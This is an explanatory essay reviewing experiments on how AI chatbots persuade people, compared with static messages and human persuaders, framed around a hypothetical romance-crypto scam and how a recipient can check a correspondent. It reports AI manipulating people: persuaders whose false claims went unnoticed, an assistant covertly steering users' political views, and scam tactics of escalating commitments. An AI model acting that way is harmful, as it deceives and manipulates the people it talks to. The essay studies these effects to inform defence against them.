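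Honest people also get help with their messages. The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages* reports that 26 percent of American adults have used AI for help with dating, and that the dating apps Match, Hinge and Bumble do not screen for it. A thoughtful question can therefore come from a program even when the sender is who they claim to be and sincerely wants to meet.

*Survey finds most online daters have suspected a match was not real* (2026) reports on a Harris Poll of 892 single American adults. Of the 649 who had used dating apps, 74 percent had at some point questioned whether a match was real. Of all the singles polled, 81 percent said they would be more likely to use an app that confirmed every profile belonged to a person. World, which commissioned the poll, promotes technology for verifying that internet users are human, so both results suit its business. The poll measured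 suspicion rather than the number of fake profiles, and a profile can be fake even when a human runs it.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones, who ran the Turing tests, advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. This advice would have helped the participants in the week-long experiment, who easily identified the program once they knew there was one. It would be less useful to someone in Carol's position, who has only one correspondent and may be writing to a person who has a program's help.

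## Does a conversation with an AI persuade more than a single message?

Vivian could have put the uncle, the app and the $500 into one text, but she wrote to Carol for a week. That may have made her pitch more convincing, or it may only have given her time to make a longer one.

Several experiments have compared conversation with a static message, a persuasive text that people read once and can't reply to. Most of them concern political opinions, and the persuader is usually an AI. In the largest study, talking to an AI changed people's opinions 40 to 50 percent more than reading a short message written by one. Smaller studies found no clear advantage, including one that used the same arguments in every format. So a conversation with an AI probably persuades more than a short message, but there is little evidence that the replies are the reason.

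### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a program can convince people that bus travel should be free. They ask everyone to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random to talk to the program, to read a message or to join a control group, which gets no persuasion at all. Afterwards everyone rates the same statement again. The effect of the conversation or the message is

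effect = average final rating in that group − average final rating in the control group

Researchers express the effect in percentage points, or points for short. If all three groups start at an average of 50 and finish at 61 after the conversation, 58 after the message and 51 in the control group, the conversation has an effect of 10 points relative to the control group and the message 7. The conversation's effect is 3 points, or 43 percent, larger than the message's. Two studies can find the same difference in points but different percentages, or the reverse.

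The control group matters because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Some forget what they chose, and others click without reading. Random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups end up further apart than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. The first rating makes the comparison more precise because researchers can allow for where each person started. Someone who starts at 90, for example, will probably finish high whichever group they are in.

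An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides. It doesn't measure trust either, since people could accept an argument for free buses from someone they would never lend money to.

### Conversation against 200 words

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with about 77,000 UK adults. Most participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take one side on a political issue. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model.

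GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more in conversation than with a single message, an advantage of 41 percent. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. If conversation had no real advantage, gaps this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The comparison includes only people who dealt with these two models, so its sample is smaller than 77,000.

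In some of the GPT-4.5 conversations, a second model scored twenty possible replies at each turn and sent the one it rated most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues left these conversations out of the comparison because GPT-4.5 had written the static message without this help.

Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the rate varied slightly between groups. This could distort the results if, for example, people left because the chatbot annoyed them. The main findings held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

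This is good evidence that a program persuades more in conversation than in a single 200-word message. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about a minute.

### Studies that found no clear advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to win and found that it didn't. They ran two experiments with 3,681 American adults in all, one about immigration and one about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the view each person started with, using one of four approaches:

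- a single message that was the same in style for everybody
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer adds no new arguments and helps people find their own reasons to change

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase in the order of this list, but the two messages and the argumentative conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. On immigration, the interview had no reliable effect. The approaches that worked moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues concluded that persuaders have a much simpler option than conversation. They add that longer or repeated conversations might do better than theirs, which took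 a few minutes at most.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), the economist Johannes Walter tried to move people towards the middle of an issue instead of to one side. The first of his two experiments compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one, so it doesn't show how a chatbot compares with static text. In the second, Americans rated a statement about reducing immigration on a seven-point scale, and Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint. Of the rest, 287 chatted with GPT-4o, 283 chatted with another participant who could earn $1 by persuading them, and 277 read a list of the same arguments that GPT-4o and the human persuaders were given.

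People who read the text, chatted with the program or talked with a human did not differ reliably in how far they ended up from the middle of the scale. Readers moved towards the middle the most, and people who chatted with the program moved less. The movement after human conversations was small enough to be chance (p = .143), although the paper's abstract reports that all three formats reduced polarisation. The study had no untreated control group, so some of the movement might have happened anyway, since people at the end of a scale can only move inwards. The lack of a control group weakens the estimate of each effect more than the comparison between formats.

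Participants enjoyed the chat with the program more than the other two formats and felt it dealt better with their concerns, but it changed their opinions no more than reading a list did. Learning something new and trusting the source both predicted a change of opinion. Enjoyment did not predict one after Walter controlled for those two factors. These are only correlations, but they resemble the earlier finding that quick, fitting replies increase liking more than trust.

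*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared conversations with single messages, using both AI and human persuaders. The study asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food that is high in saturated fat. Fifty people discussed the questions with a GPT-4 program on Telegram and fifty with another person. The other hundred read a paragraph on each question, half of them by a program and half by a person. Then everyone answered the questions again.

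People changed 19.2 percent of their answers after talking to the program and 18.4 percent after reading its paragraphs. With a human partner, they changed 23.6 percent after talking and 21.2 percent after reading. Fifty people answering five questions give 250 answers, so the program's conversations changed 48 answers and its paragraphs changed 46.

However, this experiment was a weak test of persuasion. It counted every changed answer, including changes away from what the partner had argued. The program's opinions were random, so it must often have agreed with the participant from the start and had nothing to persuade them of. A second model also shortened the program's messages, which may have removed some of the argument.

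Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, used the same five arguments and five facts in an essay, a chatbot and a text-based adventure game. The topic was either recycling or public transport. Only 43 people took part, 14 or 15 in each format, and the results depend on what the researchers asked.

Eleven of the fourteen participants who used the chatbot said afterwards that the topic had become more important to them, compared with four of the fourteen who read the essay, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .012). But the formats did not differ reliably in how many people said they felt more inclined to act, or believed more strongly that recycling or public transport works. All three questions asked people to judge how much their own minds had changed, which is less dependable than comparing ratings from before and after.

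A day later, the same people took a quiz on the five facts. Chatbot users remembered 2.93 on average, game players 2.60 and essay readers 2.07, but in such a small study these differences could easily be chance. The game players scored higher than the essay readers even though they had rated their own learning much lower (3.30 against 4.07 out of 5). So people's impressions of a conversation may be a poor guide to what they got from it. The quiz measured only memory, and somebody can remember that recycling a ton of paper saves 17 trees without caring about it.

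### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Conversation | Static text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Part of a sample of about 77,000 in the UK | About 7 turns and 9 minutes with a model | 200 words | Conversation ahead by 2.94 points (GPT-4o) and 3.60 points (GPT-4.5) |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 in the US | Six turns with GPT-4 | One message, generic or tailored | No clear difference |
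| Walter | 847 in the US | Chat with GPT-4o or a person | The same list of arguments | No reliable difference, with the largest shift after the text |
| Havin and Kleinman | 200 Hebrew speakers | Telegram chat with GPT-4 or a person | One paragraph per question | No reliable difference |
| Alavi and colleagues | 43, mostly young adults | Nearly 10 minutes with a chatbot | An essay with the same facts | Chatbot ahead on importance, but not on belief or intention |

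Some of the smaller studies may have missed a real advantage, because a study with fewer participants is less likely to detect an effect of a given size. In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven percentage points between two groups, so the study could not have detected a modest advantage. They also report a statistical test that favoured "no difference" by about 13 to 1 for the program. But such tests compare "no difference" with a range of possible differences, many of them large, so the result is weak evidence against a small one.

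Argyle and colleagues had more statistical power. They estimate that they could detect differences between approaches larger than about 1.5 points, so they should have detected a 3-point advantage like the one in the British study. A similar percentage advantage would have been harder to detect, because if a message moves people by 2.5 to 4 points, a conversation that is 41 to 52 percent more effective is ahead by only 1 to 2 points. The two studies' results therefore differ in points but may be consistent in percentage terms. Low power is a less convincing explanation for Walter's result, because the text was slightly more persuasive than the conversation.

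The choice of model alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since both Walter and Hackenburg's team used GPT-4o. It may still matter for anyone applying these results now, because the models named in these five studies all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem more persuasive in conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models and found them clearly more persuasive than videos. In one of its experiments, a chat raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

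But the newer chatbots also wrote more, typically 614 to 757 words per conversation, compared with 258 to 281 in the earlier study. The earlier chatbot's instructions were to listen, show understanding and build rapport, while the later instructions were simply to persuade or to rely on information. Any of these changes could have produced the lead. A video also differs from a written message, so neither study tests the formats directly.

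The instructions a model receives seem to affect how persuasive its conversations are. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which offered no new arguments, was often their weakest approach. In the British study, telling a model to begin by drawing out people's views made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Researchers who give a model a poor strategy may therefore underestimate how persuasive conversation can be. But that would not explain why Argyle and colleagues' *argumentative* conversation was no more persuasive than a single message.

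The topic better explains why some studies found small effects than why conversations and single messages were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues, many of which people had probably thought little about, whereas Argyle and colleagues chose two divisive American ones. In the British study, people who initially disagreed moved more than average, so Argyle and colleagues, who argued against every participant's existing view, should have found larger effects. They found smaller ones, perhaps because opinions on those two issues are harder to change. But that difficulty should reduce the effects of single messages and conversations alike.

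A chatbot probably persuades people about as much whether or not they know it is a program. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. Its immediate effect on the two groups differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale.

This leaves out the length of the conversation and the time people spend on it, which I think matter in a comparison with a 200-word message.

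The British conversations ran for about seven turns. In conversations of that length in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the chatbot wrote at least three times as many words as the 200-word message contained. If the British conversations were similar, people who talked to the program received far more argument than people who read its message, and spent longer thinking about the issue.

Conversation's advantage over a single message tends to disappear when both use the same arguments. Walter used one list of arguments for every format and found no benefit from conversation. Alavi and colleagues used the same facts in every format and found a benefit only in how important the topic felt. Argyle and colleagues summarised each program's case in a sentence and found that the core arguments were similar across formats, although a one-sentence summary can't show how many supporting facts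 each version contained. These results suggest that conversation persuades mainly by delivering more material. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that programs persuaded more when they made more checkable claims.

A better test would have one group talk with the AI and another group read the transcripts of those conversations. Both groups would read the same words from the AI, but only the first would get replies to what they had written. None of the five studies did this, so they can't separate the effect of being answered from the effect of reading more.

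### What the meta-analysis tested

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the two were almost equally persuasive. The paper found no reliable sign that this result depended on whether the format was a single message or a conversation (p = .525).

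That result is easy to misread as evidence that conversation has no advantage. What Hölbling and colleagues tested was whether the format changes the *gap* between AI and people:

(AI in conversation − human in conversation) − (AI in a message − human in a message)

Suppose AI and people both move opinions by 5 points with a single message and by 10 points in conversation. Conversation is twice as effective, but the gap between AI and people is zero in both formats, and the formula's result is also zero.

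The evidence for a gap between conversations and single messages is itself weak. The test counts eight comparisons that used single messages and four that used conversations, but the paper's table lists seven and five. Most of the single messages came from older models, so a difference between formats could be a difference between models. Two of the comparisons listed as conversations come from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, in which the human persuaders appeared on video and couldn't reply to anyone.

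When Hölbling and colleagues controlled for the model and the subject as well as the format, AI did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages (p < .001). But this analysis estimated six quantities from twelve comparisons, and they warn that the result may reflect peculiarities of those few studies. The overall finding that AI and people are about equally persuasive may also be out of date. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) found AI reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

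### Getting people to keep talking

All these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part, a limitation that matters for Carol. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and recruiting willing participants largely skips the first. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed for about seven turns when they could have left after two and still been paid, but they had signed up for a study. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped to run that research, and its account, *How do AI models persuade?*, says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study.

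A single message could have more effect in practice if most people would not have the conversation. Suppose a conversation is 50 percent more persuasive than a short message, but only one person in ten will have it, while half will read the message. The message then has more than three times the total effect. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a political campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but they judged the traditional methods much easier to use on a large scale.

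By the eighth day, Vivian no longer has this problem. Carol opens and answers every message, and she will read a long explanation of cryptocurrency that she would have deleted on the first day. The experiments could not measure this benefit, because their participants all saw the persuasive material. A week of friendly replies could therefore help a scammer a great deal even if it made no single argument more convincing.

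## What in a conversation does the persuading?

A conversation may persuade people because their partner responds to them, or because it delivers more information than a short message does. Suppose Carol asks Vivian how cryptocurrency works, and Vivian spends an evening explaining it. Vivian answers every worry Carol raises, and also supplies dozens of apparent facts about returns, withdrawals and her uncle's clients. If Carol has changed her mind by midnight, either the answers or the facts could be the reason.

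In experiments on changing people's opinions of a public policy, the information in a conversation mostly seems to persuade them more than its manner or being answered does. If being answered mattered more, a good listener should do better than a lecturer, and a partner who seems warm and human should have an advantage. The experiments are much less clear about what gets people to act, which is what Vivian needs Carol to do.

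### Slowing the AI down

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including random online workers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader argued by text for one of ten British policies, and participants didn't know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people 8.2 points further than the online workers and 4.6 points further than the debaters.

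The AI could also write far more than the debaters. A debater's average reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a second study, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI's replies to roughly a debater's length and speed. They also brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and what the AI would have written in their place.

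| Persuader | Words per message | Time to reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | About 14 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | About 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | About 10 points |

At full speed, the AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. When it was slowed down, it had no lead (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). It still held people's attention, since the slowed conversations had almost as many turns as the fast ones.

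People also rated their partners on scales from 0 to 100. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, each by about 11.8 points. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4. The AI's rating for seeming human rose by 7.5 points, even though it became less persuasive. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, also suggests that seeming human is not what persuades. Fact-based conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought the AI was human.

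Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding probably doesn't work as well as adding claims. However, a correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the correlation across individual conversations.

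The table also shows that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI made a third as many claims as before but kept about 70 percent of its effect. The first dozen claims may matter more than the next twenty-five, or much of the effect may come from something the researchers left unchanged. The coached debaters' result is harder to explain. They persuaded people as well as the slowed AI did with fewer than half as many claims, perhaps by choosing better ones.

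### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between the three. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

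In the third case, the claims would not need to be good, and the results on accuracy are discouraging. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75). People also seemed mostly unable to notice errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Carol might finish her evening with Vivian feeling well informed, but that feeling would be little evidence of whether what she had heard was correct.

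An earlier experiment points to confident wording instead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that part of an AI's lead over human persuaders was associated with its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

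### Does it help to feel heard?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared claims and listening more directly in their 2025 study of 707 political issues by telling models which to rely on. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to draw out people's views first worked less well than either. That instruction imitated deep canvassing, a campaign technique that relies on listening without judging. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

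Human canvassers have changed minds in long, sympathetic conversations, so a program's listening may count for less than a person's. But listening may not be what makes human canvassers persuasive either. Roni Porat, Erik Santoro, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had trained canvassers hold ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. They randomised separately whether the canvasser shared a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), good listening increased trust and made people less defensive without necessarily persuading them. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* concludes that what people say may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

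This is the most direct test of the idea that people are persuaded because someone responds to them, and the result counts against it. A canvasser who listens well may improve people's opinion of the canvasser without changing their opinion of immigration.

Listening could still help a persuader choose what to say. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave needs an explanation of the flag. A persuader has to hear that reason before answering it, so giving the relevant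 information requires a contingent reply.

In the 2025 study of political issues, giving models background details about each person, such as age and party, added only 0.43 points on average, which shows that such details add little to a conversation. This doesn't contradict the previous point. Every model in the study could already read and answer what the person wrote, so the result doesn't show how persuasive the conversation would have been if the model had ignored the person's replies.

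### What the slowed AI could still do

The slowed AI still read and answered each message, as the fast version did. So even if answering what a person wrote made every persuader five points more effective, comparing the two versions would not have revealed it.

Slowing the AI made its replies shorter as well as later. In Lew and Walther's simulated shop chats, fitting replies reliably increased trust only when they were also fast. Some of the 4.2-point difference between the fast and slow AI could therefore be due to the wait rather than the shorter replies. To find out, researchers could send long replies after 92 seconds to one group and short replies immediately to another.

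The ratings are also inconclusive. Ratings for argument strength and learning fell the most, which supports the explanation that information persuades people, but people also felt less understood. They gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated the arguments as strong because they were already convinced.

The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and they discussed policies that might come up in an election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people often persuade friends or patients who already trust them, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the listener trusts. Carol thinks of Vivian as a friend, so her case is partly outside what they tested.

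### What repetition adds

If responding to people is what persuades them, persuasion should build up as the relationship does. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants debate a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 in a single conversation and report their belief after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 belief records into two groups. In one, 44 people ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. In the other, 40 people moved by about 44 points on average. Most of this shift came early, and they then drifted partly back.

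Growing rapport should not produce that pattern. But most of the conversations lasted only four turns, and the first message presented the first arguments as well as making the first impression. The sorting method also divides people into groups even when they lie along a continuum, so the result does not establish that half of people are immovable.

Liu and colleagues studied a longer series of exchanges. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, while a chat partner argued for one of two answers to each question. The partner was either a person, who also earned money for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, chosen at random, the partner had to argue for the wrong answer. At the start, participants followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's. The rate at which they followed Claude's advice then fell by about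 one percentage point per question, while the rate for human partners stayed level.

The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants who remained at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 61 percent of the time afterwards, compared with 73 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human partner had almost no effect, so stubbornness doesn't explain the difference well. People who caught the AI being wrong seem to have trusted it less afterwards. But they had to know something about the question already to catch it, so Carol could catch Vivian in a mistake about dogs more easily than in one about cryptocurrency.

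*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who had four conversations with an AI, a week apart, always on the same topic, such as climate change. Their conviction in their original position mostly changed little. How much they felt the AI had influenced them, and how human it seemed to them, varied more. People who trusted language models more also reported more influence. A person can evidently feel influenced without giving up a conviction, but these were self-reports, everyone talked to an AI, and the website prompted participants to challenge what the AI told them. The experiment therefore can't show how much four conversations with a determined persuader would achieve.

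A field experiment lasted longer and had a control group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use for tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, some participants' assistants began to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They did so only in passing, when the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks later, some of the participants whose assistants had never done this had one conversation about basic income with a different chatbot, which openly tried to persuade them.

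The single conversation raised support for the side the chatbot argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of passing remarks raised it by 1 point, which could be chance, though a small effect did show up on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions. Four in ten people in the group meant to receive these remarks never got one. Even after allowing for that, the remarks had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings for such remarks were no more persuaded than others.

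Participants had come to trust the assistant somewhat more during the first four weeks, yet its remarks persuaded them far less than one conversation with a new chatbot did. The remarks came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so this result is also evidence that information does the persuading. If Vivian is like the assistant, her casual mention of an uncle on the eighth day persuades Carol little by itself, and the long explanation Carol then asks for persuades her much more. But the assistant planned trips rather than asking after the dog as a friend would, and the experiment didn't test whether friendship would have given the remarks more weight.

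### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants from the contest with the debaters again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

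Changes in other beliefs may fade more slowly. Costello and colleagues found that conspiracy beliefs were still lower two months after the conversations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes in moral judgement after about two weeks, but had only 47 participants.

The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that people had not just been humouring the researchers. They also suggest that a single conversation has little influence on an election many months away. This is less comforting for Carol, because Vivian needs her to stay convinced only until she sends the money, and can renew the effect every morning. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would keep opinions from drifting back.

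### Changing minds and getting people to act

If Carol comes to believe that cryptocurrency is a good investment, she loses no money until she acts on that belief by sending $500. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. They had 14,779 British adults talk with a model for about seven minutes, some of them about a real petition. To sign it, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

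The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised them by 21.2 points, and leading people through a series of growing commitments raised them by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

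The comparisons used only fifteen and eight data points, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, which left little difference in signatures to explain. But the two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom the AI prompted to act rather than convinced.

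The growing commitments resemble Vivian's requests to Carol. She asks Carol to install an app, then to put in $500, and after a small profit she can ask for more. Each request is easier to make in a conversation, because Vivian can wait until Carol has agreed to the previous one.

The AI did use facts in the donation experiment that followed the policy contests. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the charity. The AI's instructions were to explain what donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from its facts and how much from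 its manner. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These results help explain the experiments in which people felt a connection before they complied. In the week-long texting study, participants felt closer to the program than to the human partner, and more of them installed its app. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a three-way chat in which people changed their attitudes more after watching the persuader convince another AI. They changed most when an icebreaker chat came first. Neither result conflicts with the slowed-AI finding, because installing an app is an action and the icebreaker worked alongside another influence. The texting study doesn't prove that connection causes compliance, because the researchers did not assign closeness at random. A fairer test would have strangers and week-long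 correspondents make the same request in the same words.

Connection probably matters more for claims that rest only on the speaker's word. A stranger's argument that free buses would reduce traffic can persuade people who know nothing about the stranger, and they can look up what happened in cities that tried it. Vivian's most important claims are that her uncle exists, that he made money and that he will help Carol do the same. Carol has only Vivian's word for these, so she will believe them only as far as she trusts Vivian. A week of fitting replies could therefore matter far more in a scam than in an argument about buses.

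## What can a recipient check that the correspondent does not control?

Carol could ask Vivian for more details or photographs, but Vivian would choose what to send. Carol would learn more from something Vivian could not have arranged.

Some checks are as simple as calling a number the recipient has had for years. Others use cryptography to record which key signed a message or how a picture was made. Both kinds can be good evidence of identity but are rarely evidence of honesty, and many work only between people who already know each other.

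### Information that a person cannot fake

In 2002, Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed warranting theory, which predicts that people forming an impression of someone online give more weight to information that the person cannot easily control or fake. They called such information a warrant. If Vivian writes that she volunteers for mountain rescue, a newspaper photograph of her with the rescue team would be a warrant, because she would have needed the newspaper's help to fake it, whereas anyone can type the claim.

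The theory defines warranting value by how far the reader *believes* the information is "immune to manipulation by the person to whom it refers". If Carol thinks strangers wrote the glowing reviews of the uncle's platform, the reviews will impress her even if Vivian's colleagues wrote them all.

Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues tested the theory with invented Facebook profiles of a "Chris Smith" in *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2009). In the first experiment, 115 American students each saw one profile and believed they would soon talk to its owner. Chris's own entries suggested either a shy or an outgoing person, as did messages from Chris's friends, and the entries and messages sometimes disagreed. The students rated how outgoing Chris seemed, from 1 to 5.

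| | Friends suggest Chris is shy | Friends suggest Chris is outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chris claims to be shy | 2.22 | 2.98 |
| Chris claims to be outgoing | 3.99 | 4.27 |

The friends' messages moved the ratings by about half a point on average, and Chris's own entries moved them by about a point and a half. The researchers counted this as tentative support for the theory because the friends' messages had an effect, but the theory predicts that those messages would have the larger effect.

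In the second experiment, 125 students rated Chris's looks. Compliments from friends raised the attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while Chris's own boasts, if anything, lowered it. This fits the theory, but the effect was small and only just significant (p = .047, on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction). Students also thought Chris was less honest when Chris claimed to be good-looking, whatever the friends wrote.

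Later studies have not settled the matter. In *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, Rosenthal-Stott, Dicks and Fielding (2015) showed nine profiles to each of 40 women and found the opposite result for looks: the women's ratings depended on the profile owner's posts, not on friends' posts. Friends' posts mattered more when the women judged whether they would like the owner as a friend. If the owner's own posts were flattering, replacing kind messages from friends with hostile ones lowered the rating from 5.94 to 3.83 out of 7. If the owner had admitted to being selfish or cruel, the same change lowered it only from 3.45 to 2.41. People have little reason to invent something bad about themselves, so readers may see no need to check an admission against what friends say. A swindler could exploit this by confessing to a small fault, such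 as an early loss on a bad trade.

In *Bragging on Facebook* (2017), a study of 136 people, Scott and Ravenscroft found that friends' posts made a profile's owner seem more modest and popular, while her own posts made her seem more confident and physically attractive. The clearest recent support is Cherney's *Exploration of the Source-Impression Relationship in Warranting Theory* (2023), in which 330 students read a lecturer's own web page and then student reviews. The reviews influenced them more than the page did, and they thought the lecturer had less control over the reviews. But that belief mostly did not explain the reviews' greater influence, and everyone read the reviews last, which may have added to their effect.

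So people do listen to third parties, though less consistently than the theory predicts. None of these experiments tested whether the friends were right, or whether readers could tell real friends from fake ones. Someone who runs Vivian's account can also run ten accounts posing as her friends. Carol therefore has to ask whether Vivian could have produced the evidence, and she can't tell that from her first impression.

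### Checking on someone you already know

Suppose Carol gets another text from an unknown number. The sender calls her Mum, says he has dropped his phone in the sink, and an hour later asks for $900 for rent. Carol does have a son, Daniel, and the messages sound like him.

Carol can call the number she has had for Daniel for years. If he answers and confirms the request, she has good evidence of identity, because an impostor would have had to take over his phone or his number. Fraudsters occasionally do this, for example by persuading a phone company to move a customer's number to a new SIM card. More commonly, Daniel may be at work and not pick up. Carol already expects no answer because of the story about the sink, so his silence may seem to confirm the text.

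Carol has to call Daniel on a number she already had or looked up herself, since a number in the message would reach whoever sent it. An incoming call that shows Daniel's name is weaker evidence than a call she makes, because callers can fake the number on the screen.

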